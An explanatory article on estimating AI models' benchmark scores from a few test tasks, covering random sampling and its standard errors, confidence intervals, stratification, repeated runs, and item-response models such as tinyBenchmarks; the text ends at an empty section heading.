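# Estimating AI capabilities and risks from a small number of test tasks

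## What is being estimated when a model is given only a few tasks?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring each answer, and running an AI model on one is the standard way to measure what the model can do. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix or errands on the web. Benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of tasks, and a full run takes time and money, so evaluators frequently run a model on a few tasks and estimate its scores on the rest. The simplest method is random sampling, in which the evaluator draws tasks with equal probability and reports the average score. Researchers have also proposed methods that choose tasks deliberately or use other information to predict the missing scores. Whether these do better than random sampling depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate, and "the model's score" can mean several things.

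### The task pool and the response table

The task pool is the full set of tasks from which an evaluator picks a small test. A response table shows results on the pool, with one row per model and one column per task. In the made-up table below, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Evaluators have already run three past models, A, B and C, on the whole pool, but could run the new model, D, on only two tasks.

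| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Full-pool score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Past model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Past model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| New model D | 1 | blank | blank | 0 | blank | blank | unknown |

D solved one of the two tasks it was given, an average of 50%. Its score on the full pool of six tasks could be from 17%, if it would fail the remaining four, to 83%, if it would solve them all. The methods differ in how they handle the four missing results.

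Real tables are larger, and their cells often hold fractions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses a table of 101 agents and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act over many steps. Each agent attempted each task five times, so a cell holds a success rate such as 0.6, and filling a table of this size takes about 45,000 attempts.

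### What a full run costs

One run of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults, cost between $715 and $935 for each of three leading models in June 2026, according to leaderboard figures compiled in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That is less than $2 a task. Evaluations cost much more per task when each task is a long project. In PaperBench, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full evaluation at about $9,500, or $475 a paper.

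These prices multiply with the number of models and repeated runs. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with a single attempt at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight attempts at each task, which would show how reliably an agent succeeds, would cost roughly $320,000. Developers also pay again each time they test whether a change to a model helped.

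Testers can run out of time before they run out of money. The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some safety testers say they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release.

### The fixed pool and the wider domain

If the evaluator could afford to fill in D's whole row, the average of that row would be the fixed-pool average. Most research on small tests treats this average as the true value to estimate. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states the aim formally. A full evaluation collects an outcome for every task and combines them into a result. A compressed evaluation collects outcomes for only a subset of tasks, may add other information, and applies a rule to estimate the full result. It succeeds if its estimate is within a chosen tolerance of the full result and it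 costs less than the full evaluation.

Most people, though, care about software faults of that kind in general, including ones nobody has reported yet, rather than 500 particular faults. The domain average is the average over that larger population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the fixed-pool average "benchmark accuracy" and the domain average "generalized accuracy".

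Running every task in a pool gives the fixed-pool average exactly, but only an estimate of the domain average. If a model solves 300 of the 500 tasks in a pool, its fixed-pool average is 60%, and nothing remains to estimate. For the domain average, the 500 tasks are themselves only a sample. If they were drawn at random from the domain, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A random test of 100 tasks would have had a standard error of about 4.9 points, so running the other 400 more than halves the error but doesn't remove it. Even 2.2 points is optimistic, because people who build benchmarks usually select tasks by hand and rarely draw them at random.

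The choice between these two quantities can change the conclusion of a comparison. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of that publication, compares intervals for both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An evaluator may therefore be justified in saying that one model did better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at questions like these. The opposite mistake, overstating uncertainty, occurs when an evaluator applies the usual standard error formula to the fixed-pool average of a full run. That formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, suits the domain average.

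Even the fixed-pool average can change from one full run to the next, because language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. Ling and colleagues distinguish recovering one completed table of results from estimating the model's expected accuracy, which even a full run measures with sampling error. This error matters more for some sets of questions than for others. NIST compares two task sets from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which the tested models averaged about 83%. Results on "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than results on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Repeated attempts would therefore steady the "Formal Fallacies" average more.

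What is being estimated also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must be consistent over eight runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

Some researchers try to estimate more than an average score. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) tries to predict how models will do on new questions, including questions from a different kind of benchmark, and treats this as harder than estimating a fixed benchmark's score from a few of its questions. A method's accuracy on a fixed set of questions doesn't show that it can also predict performance on new ones.

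### Rankings, abilities, profiles and rare failures

Often the evaluator only wants to know which model is better. Overestimating every model's score by five points leaves the ranking intact, but when two models are close, even a tiny error can reverse it. The ranking may also depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks, in which case the question has no answer until that mix is specified. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations Using an Estimands Framework* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) compared two small language models on a benchmark of formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore leads overall if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral leads if fewer are.

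An ability is a position on a scale that a statistical model assumes underlies the answers. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate it from which tasks a test-taker solved as well as how many, so they can place AI models that took different tasks on one scale. This requires assuming that one number, or a few, accounts for the pattern of successes. Evaluators often make a looser version of that assumption without saying so. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities.

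A profile gives a separate score for each domain, such as law, chemistry and programming. It is harder to estimate than an overall average because each score is based on only some of the tasks. If a hundred random tasks are spread evenly over ten domains, each domain has ten, and at a success rate of 60% the standard error for one domain is about 15 percentage points.

Safety evaluators may want to know the rate of a rare failure, such as complying with a dangerous request. An average over a few tasks gives little information about that rate. If a model fails on one task in a thousand, a test of 100 randomly chosen tasks will miss the failure about nine times in ten.

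### Bias and variance

An estimate can miss its target because of variance or systematic error. Variance measures how much the estimate would change if the evaluator drew different tasks. Suppose D would solve tasks 1, 2 and 3 and fail the other three, for a full-pool score of 50%. There are 15 possible pairs of tasks. Nine contain one success and one failure and give exactly 50%, three give 100%, and three give 0%. The average over all 15 pairs is 50%, so random sampling has no systematic error here, but a single draw misses by 50 points two times in five, and the mean absolute error is 20 points.

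Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the samples an evaluator might have drawn. Binette and Reiter built an example in which two programs grouped 400 photographs of 40 people by person. They scored the programs with the F-score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. On all 400 photographs, the programs scored 0.87 and 0.73. Binette and Reiter then drew ten people at random, scored both programs on only those people's photographs, and repeated this 20,000 times. The better program still averaged 0.87, but the worse one averaged 0.90 and scored higher in 66% of the draws. More draws of ten people would not have corrected this, because photographs of ten people contain proportionally far fewer pairs of different faces than photographs of forty, so a program has fewer chances to confuse one person with another.

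Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a plain average of task scores, which is what most benchmarks report. As that example shows, its estimate of a measure like the F-score can be biased.

The mean squared error of any estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. Random sampling has a large variance when there are few tasks, so a slightly biased method can have a lower total error if it reduces the variance enough. The danger is that the bias can go unnoticed until somebody runs the full pool, whereas the evaluator can see the variance by drawing another sample of tasks.

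### What each method adds to the observed scores

Random sampling uses D's two scores and nothing else. Any method that does better must get its extra information from somewhere.

The most obvious way to fill in D's missing results is to use those of past models. D solved task 1 and failed task 4, as B and C did. Both of those models solved task 3 and failed tasks 5 and 6, and only one of them solved task 2. Filling D's blanks the same way, with a half for task 2, gives 2.5 out of 6, or 42%. If D's true score is 50%, this estimate is off by 8 points, compared with an average of 20 points for a random pair of tasks. Item-response models do this more systematically, by estimating each task's difficulty from past models' answers. But no past model solved task 6, so a method that relies on past results will predict that a new model fails it too, and will underestimate a model that is stronger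 than all its predecessors.

The text of the tasks is available before any model is run. If tasks 1 and 3 are both about fractions, success on one makes success on the other more likely. A computer can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar tasks close together. Predicting scores from embeddings also requires an assumption about the score function, which relates a task's position to the model's score on it. Bayesian quadrature assumes that nearby tasks tend to have similar scores, uses this to predict scores on the untested tasks, and averages the predictions. Low-discrepancy designs use a similar assumption only to choose tasks. They spread the test tasks evenly over the embedding space and then take a plain average of the scores. Both methods lose their advantage if tasks with similar text make different demands on the model, or if tasks with different text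 test the same skill.

Prediction correction can start from any of these sources. It runs the new model on randomly drawn tasks, measures how far the predictions are off on average, and adjusts the estimate by that amount. Poor predictions then make the estimate less precise but need not bias it.

Most of the research on such methods for language models dates from 2024 or later. Ling and colleagues surveyed 119 papers, covering work through August 2026. Of these, 65 deal with tests that are fixed before the main evaluation begins, 36 with adaptive tests, which use the answers so far to decide what to ask next or when to stop, and 18 with analysis of benchmarks or the reliability of the methods. Among the papers on fixed tests, 26 rely mainly on past results for a single benchmark, ten on task content or a sampling rule, and 15 on an easily obtained signal from the new model itself, such as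 its confidence or a short trial run. The other 14 compress several benchmarks together. Fixed tests can run all at once and can give every model the same tasks. Adaptive tests can focus on areas where the new model's results are still in doubt, but they proceed in rounds and may give each model different tasks.

Ling and colleagues found no fraction of tasks that is safe to drop from every benchmark. The papers' set-ups differ so much that their accuracy figures are hard to compare. A small reported error is informative only when compared with the error of random sampling from the same task pool, with the same models and the same budget.

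## How much does a random sample of tasks tell you?

Suppose a model would solve a share p of the tasks in a large pool. An evaluator draws one task at random and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected result is p. Its variance, the expected squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

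standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 tasks and a true score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, or 5.2 points. To improve on random sampling, another method has to get its average error below 5.2 points with 50 tasks. Both the standard error and the average error shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving them takes four times as many tasks, or 200.

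The formula assumes a pool so large that the draws hardly deplete it. In practice an evaluator never draws the same task twice, so each task they run leaves less of the pool unknown. The finite-pool correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of tasks in the pool and n is the number drawn. For 50 tasks from a pool of 500, the standard error falls from 6.5 to 6.2 points. For 50 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it falls to 4.3, and if all 89 are run, it is zero. The correction applies to the fixed-pool average, not to the domain average.

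Real results fit the formula well. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 40 random tasks from the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a system's score across draws was typically 7.1 points. For a system that solves 70% of the tasks, the corrected formula gives 7.0 points.

The derivation doesn't depend on what the tasks are about or how past models did on them. Drawing the tasks at random is enough to make the average unbiased, and the evaluator can estimate the standard error from the same answers by substituting the observed score for p. Random sampling therefore works on a new benchmark and for a model stronger than all its predecessors.

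### Small samples and scores near 0 or 100%

The usual 95% interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluations with many questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. For 35 successes in 50 tasks, the interval runs from 57% to 83%, which is reasonable. But if a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though 20 tasks are too few to show that the model would never fail.

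Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated benchmarks to measure how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain a model's true accuracy. The simulated models' true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Resampling the observed answers (the bootstrap) didn't fix the problem.

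They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true score p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed score. With s for the observed score and z = 1.96, its ends are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts by treating all true scores as equally likely, and after the test the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. The middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. In these examples the two agree closely:

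| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 57–83% | 56–81% | 56–81% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. None of the three includes the finite-pool correction, so they are also somewhat too wide when the test uses a large share of a fixed pool.

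### Comparing two models

Small differences between models are much harder to measure than the models' individual scores. Suppose two models score near 70% and an evaluator wants to detect a 2-point gap between them with a standard error of 1 point. If each model is tested on its own random sample of n tasks, the variances of the two scores add up to 2 × 0.21 / n, so a standard error of 1 point requires 4,200 tasks per model.

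If both models take the same tasks, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of that error cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is then 2 × 0.21 × (1 − ρ) / n, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. In this example, 1,680 tasks are enough if the correlation is 0.6. The error depends on the share of tasks that only one model solves, here about 17%, because tasks that both solve or both fail add nothing to the gap.

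A correlation of 0.6 is a little optimistic for an arbitrary pair of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That implies a correlation near 0.5, which would raise the required number of tasks to 2,100.

Even these numbers are low, because a true gap of two standard errors reaches the usual 5% significance threshold only about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance, the number is the variance of a single paired difference times (1.96 + 0.84)², divided by the squared gap, which comes to about 3,300 shared tasks in the example above. If the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are treated as a sample from a wider domain, the smallest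 gap an evaluator could expect to detect with them is about 5 points.

Failing to find a difference between two models isn't evidence that they are equally good, though developers often present it that way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals to calculate how many tasks it takes to show that two models are within 2 points of each other. The median pair disagreed on 12% of tasks. At that rate, it takes 1,855 shared tasks, or 7,722 if the analysis treats the two runs as separate samples. Both figures assume that the models are equally good, and would be higher if they weren't.

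If an evaluator only wants to know which of two agents would score higher on the full benchmark, the share of tasks they need to run depends heavily on the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, required few wrong verdicts and allowed at most a quarter of comparisons to stay undecided. Meeting both requirements took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, but 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

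### Stratified sampling

An evaluator who knows something about the tasks can use that knowledge and still sample at random. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into groups, draws tasks at random from each, and weights each group's average by the group's share of the pool. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the groups are poorly chosen.

With proportional allocation, each group supplies test tasks in proportion to its size. This removes the part of the variance that comes from drawing too many easy or too many hard tasks by chance. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks in one half of a pool and 50% in the other. The average variance within the halves is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the whole pool, so the standard error for 50 tasks falls from 6.5 to 5.8 points. Without grouping, matching that would take about 12 more tasks. If the model solved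 75% and 65% instead, the standard error would be 6.4 points and grouping would barely help. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the limiting case, in which accuracy is the same in every group and proportional stratification gains nothing.

Topic labels are therefore less useful than difficulty labels, unless the topics differ in difficulty. Qiu reweighted the 40-task samples from SWE-bench Verified by difficulty after drawing them, and the typical error fell from 7.1 points to about 5.5. But difficulty labels usually come from past models' results, and one advantage of random sampling is that it doesn't need such results.

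Neyman allocation samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, so groups with more variable results get more tasks. In the 90% and 50% example, it would take 19 tasks from the easy half and 31 from the hard half, for a standard error of 5.7 points instead of 5.8. The evaluator has to guess the standard deviations in advance, and a bad guess can waste the budget. In tests on image classifiers, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found a large gain on one dataset and almost none on another. On a third, the allocation gave too few samples to a highly variable group.

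Taking many tasks from a few groups makes an estimate less precise, whereas stratifying makes it more precise. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The score varied by 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and by 9.2 when they came from ten. The ordinary error formula doesn't account for this because it treats ten variants of one problem as ten independent pieces of evidence. That formula works for a simple random sample from a fixed pool if evaluators want only the average for that pool. To estimate the average for the whole domain, they need a formula that treats each family of related tasks as a unit. Miller found that using such a formula tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions per reading passage.

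### More tasks or more runs?

Because a model's answers vary between attempts, each task has its own success rate. Call the variance of those rates across tasks B, and the average variance between attempts at the same task W. For n tasks with r runs each, the variance of the score is

(B + W/r) / n

Miller derives this split, and so does *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025). Repeated runs reduce only the part from W, while additional tasks reduce both parts. With a fixed total of T runs, the variance is (rB + W) / T, which is smallest with one run per task (r = 1). If the pool still has unused tasks and every run costs the same, the evaluator should use the next run on a new task.

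Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On about 80% of the problems a model passed every time or failed every time. For the median model W was only about a third of B, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by no more than 14%. Applied to the 50-task example, that ratio gives the following:

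| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 tasks, 4 runs each | 200 | 5.8 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 5.6 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues set the models to answer with little randomness, and repeating tasks helps more when answers vary more. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. W, the variance between runs of the same task, is then twice B, the variance between tasks, and running every task a second time cuts the variance of the average score by a third.

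New tasks can also be expensive if somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per task as √((W/B) × (c/g)), where c is the cost of a new task and g is the cost of a run. At their median ratio of W to B, five runs per task are optimal only when a new task costs about 73 times as much as a run. The pool of tasks may also run out. For the fixed-pool average, the finite-pool correction then reduces the B part to zero, and only repeat runs can reduce what remains.

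Repeated runs matter more when two models are compared on the same tasks, because the pairing cancels much of the variance between tasks (B) but none of the variance between runs (W). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable if each runs once per problem, but only by 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages many runs.

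The evaluator should first average the runs within each task, then calculate the standard error from those averages, however many runs there are. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

### Sizing a sample by simulation

Evaluators who have full results for a few past models can also find a sample size by experiment. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, start from the full results of seven models. For each candidate size, they draw 10,000 random subsets, record the largest gap in each subset between any model's subset score and its full score, and take the 95th percentile of those gaps. They increase the size step by step and stop at the first size that lowers this percentile by less than 1 point from the previous size. They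 then draw one random subset of that size and use it for every later model.

This gave 1,500 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU (a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects), 400 of the 1,319 in GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 250 of the 541 in IFEval (a test of whether models follow instructions). The 95th percentiles at those sizes were 2.3, 4.1 and 4.5 points. For MMLU, the simulation adds little to the formula. For a model that scores 67%, 1.96 corrected standard errors on 1,500 questions come to 2.2 points. The stopping rule is also somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the gain from the last step rather than on the error itself, and the steps were 500 questions for MMLU but 50 for IFEval.

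At these sizes, stratifying by category or by clusters of similar text did no better than a plain random draw. The more likely reason seems to be that the categories and clusters differed too little in difficulty. Das and colleagues attribute the result to the samples already being large enough, but stratification removes roughly the same fraction of the variance at any sample size.

Reusing one subset has the advantage of making all later comparisons paired, but it also keeps an unlucky draw in use. For most later models, the subset score was within about 2.5 points of the full score, but a compressed version of the model Phi-4-mini scored 54% on the IFEval subset and 62% on the whole benchmark.

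## How do item-response models turn a few answers into a score?

A random sample of tasks can be harder than the pool it came from, and a plain average then underrates the AI model being tested. Item-response models correct for this by accounting for how difficult each task was for earlier AI models. Exams such as the SAT and the GRE use the same method.

### The logistic models

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. It gives the probability that a model solves a task as

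P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal the probability is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. The zero point is arbitrary, and evaluators usually put it at the average ability of the past models.

The two-parameter model adds the task's discrimination, a:

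P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the task's difficulty. If a is zero, weak and strong models do equally well, and if it is negative, stronger models do worse.

The three-parameter model allows for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model gets the task right, which is about 0.25 for a question with four options. For a task of difficulty 1, the three models give these probabilities:

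| Model | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Three-parameter, a = 2, c = 0.25 | 34% | 63% | 91% |

### What the models assume

All three models assume that one number describes a test-taker's ability on every task. They also assume that answers are independent once ability is fixed, so that solving one task doesn't change the chance of solving another. Several questions about the same reading passage would violate this, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that independence is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. The models also assume that a task has the same difficulty, discrimination and guessing value for every AI model. This fails, for example, if an AI model was trained mainly on law, because legal tasks are easier for it than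 their fitted difficulties imply.

These assumptions are strong, but a common way of reading benchmark scores already relies on them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts by assuming that the average score captures everything a test reveals about a model's ability. If so, solving task 1 and failing task 2 must be as good a sign of ability as failing task 1 and solving task 2. That can be true only if the difference between the two tasks' log-odds of success is the same at every level of ability. Together with independence, this leads to the one-parameter model. An average used only to describe results on a fixed pool of tasks needs no such assumption.

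How well a single ability fits depends on the tasks. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the one-parameter model to 172 language models on 22 sets of questions. When they paired correct and wrong answers left out of the fit, the fitted model gave the correct answer a higher probability in 83% of pairs. Giving each language model a separate ability for each set of questions raised this only to 87%.

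Within MMLU, though, subjects differ widely in how much of the variation between models one underlying component explains. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that it accounted for 64% in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. Item-response models with several abilities can relax the assumption of a single ability, but they have more numbers to estimate.

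### From five answers to a score

The evaluator first estimates the tasks' properties from past models' answers, then estimates the new model's ability from its answers on the test. The evaluator then predicts the new model's results on the remaining tasks and averages the observed and predicted results.

Suppose a pool has 25 tasks and, based on past results, five are at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A new model takes five of these tasks and solves three. The table shows its chance of solving each of the five at three possible abilities, under the one-parameter item-response model.

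| Test task | Difficulty | Result | Ability 0 | Ability 1.12 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | solved | 73% | 89% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | solved | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | solved | 27% | 53% | 73% |
| 4 | 1 | failed | 27% | 53% | 73% |
| 5 | 2 | failed | 12% | 29% | 50% |
| Expected successes | | 3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The usual estimate, called the maximum-likelihood estimate, is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Multiplying the chances of the three successes and two failures gives a probability of 6% at ability 0, 12% at ability 1.12 and 8% at ability 2. The probability is highest at 1.12, where the expected number of successes equals the actual number.

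At that ability, the model should solve 96% of the tasks with difficulty −2, 89% of those with difficulty −1, and 75%, 53% and 29% of those with difficulties 0, 1 and 2. Adding these chances over the 20 untested tasks gives 14.1 expected successes. With the three observed successes, the estimated score is 17.1 out of 25, or 69%. This is higher than the plain average of 60% because the test tasks had an average difficulty of 0.6, compared with 0 for the whole pool.

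Five answers still leave a lot of doubt. Even if the item-response model and the task difficulties are exactly right, the standard error is about 1 unit for the ability estimate and about 14 percentage points for the estimated pool score. The plain average of five random tasks from this pool would have a standard error of about 19 points.

Under the one-parameter model, only the number of successes affects the ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, it also matters which tasks the AI system solved. Suppose tasks 3 and 4 are equally difficult, but task 3 has a discrimination of 2, task 4 has 0.5 and the others have 1. A system that solves three tasks, including task 3 but not task 4, gets an ability estimate of 1.6. If it solves task 4 instead of task 3, the estimate is 0.6.

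If a model solves all five tasks, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by starting from a prior, a distribution of the abilities they considered plausible before the test. But a prior centred on past models pulls the estimate for a much stronger new model down towards their level.

### tinyBenchmarks

Researchers had already used item-response models to study benchmarks and rank language models. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) were the first to use them to estimate full benchmark scores from a few tasks. Their version of the two-parameter model gives each language model between 2 and 15 abilities, and each task a separate discrimination for each ability. For tasks with graded scores, they choose a cut-off that turns each score into right or wrong while keeping the overall average about the same.

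They also use the fitted properties to choose the test. A clustering algorithm can sort the pool into, say, 100 groups of tasks with similar difficulty and discriminations. The test consists of the task nearest the centre of each group, called an anchor point. If a group holds 3% of the pool, the result on its anchor point gets a weight of 3%. The weighted average of the anchor results is already an estimate of the full score.

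Maia Polo and colleagues offer two further estimators. The first, p-IRT, works like the example above: it keeps the observed answers, predicts the rest and averages them all. Its random error is small, but if the item-response model is wrong, the predictions are biased, and a few more test tasks do little to help. The second, gp-IRT, mixes p-IRT with the weighted average of the anchor points. The weight on the anchor average is

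bias² / (bias² + variance)

where the bias is p-IRT's typical error and the variance is that of the anchor average. To estimate the bias, they fit the model to some of the past models and measure its errors on the others. If p-IRT is typically off by 2 points and the score variance is 0.2 per task, their default formula gives the anchor average a weight of 19% with 30 test tasks and 44% with 100. The evaluator relies more on direct evidence as it accumulates.

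They tested this on public results for 395 language models, treating three-quarters as past models and the rest as new ones. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the best version's estimates were off by about 2 points on average, both when the new models were selected at random and when they were the most recent ones. In the random selection, the error stayed below about 4 points for all but one very weak model.

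This is a 140-fold reduction in questions compared with the full benchmark, as Maia Polo and colleagues say, but only about a threefold reduction compared with random sampling. By the standard error formula, 100 random questions would give an average error of 3.7 points for a model that scores 70%, and it would take about 340 to bring that down to 2 points. The method also needs complete results from nearly 300 past models.

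The method also relies on the same tasks being hard for new models as for past ones. The item-response version was only slightly less accurate on 40 models specialised in areas such as code, biology and finance than on ordinary models. A version that chose anchor points directly from past models' right and wrong answers lost more accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, and after a rapid rise in capabilities. They recommend refitting the task properties regularly with newer models.

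### The cost of fitting task properties

Fitting, also called calibration, has to estimate abilities and task properties together. Truong and colleagues describe the usual procedure in their study of the 172 models. It starts with provisional difficulties and calculates how probable each past model's answers are, averaging over the abilities that model might have. It then adjusts the difficulties to make those answers more probable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

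The computation takes little work compared with collecting the answers. Every task needs results from many past models, so the work of collecting them grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Public leaderboards provide these results for popular benchmarks but not for new ones. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in the estimated task properties shrinks with the square root of the number of past models. Running the same models again reduces the noise in their results but doesn't increase the number of models.

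Exam boards can often calibrate a test on thousands of people, but a benchmark may have results from fewer than 100 models, many of them built in similar ways. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that traditional fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of task properties when there were few past models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve, for instance because they formed clusters.

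A small response table also favours simple item-response models. In Truong and colleagues' data, the two- and three-parameter versions predicted left-out answers no better than the one-parameter version. They attribute this to having too few language models to estimate the extra parameters well.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Truong and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty of each new question from its wording, so that they wouldn't have to collect answers to it. They converted each question, preceded by a short description of its benchmark, into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They fitted a linear formula that turns an embedding into a difficulty, choosing the weights that made past models' answers as probable as possible. The fitted formula can estimate the difficulty of a question that no model has answered.

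Predicted difficulties worked about as well as ordinary fitted ones, including on questions left out of the fit. This is encouraging for benchmarks that resemble existing ones, but it doesn't show that the formula would work on an unfamiliar type of task. Text may also miss much of what makes a task hard for AI models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a neural network that estimates each task's properties. When they gave it text embeddings in place of plain task labels, the share of answers it predicted correctly fell from 80% to 78%. They argue that questions with similar meanings can behave differently as test items. Past answers therefore seem to be a better guide than text, which is most useful when there are no past answers.

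Truong and colleagues also compared ability estimates with plain averages. They scored a model on 50 random questions and used the score to predict which of another 50 it would get right. Predictions from ability and difficulty ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because a plain average gives every question the same predicted chance of a correct answer and so could not have done better than 50%. In a fairer experiment, they scored the same model on deliberately easy and hard sets of 100 questions. The plain averages moved with the difficulty of the set, while the ability estimates stayed close to the value from the full data. Ability estimates are therefore more useful when evaluators have to compare models that took different tasks.

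### Using answer probabilities

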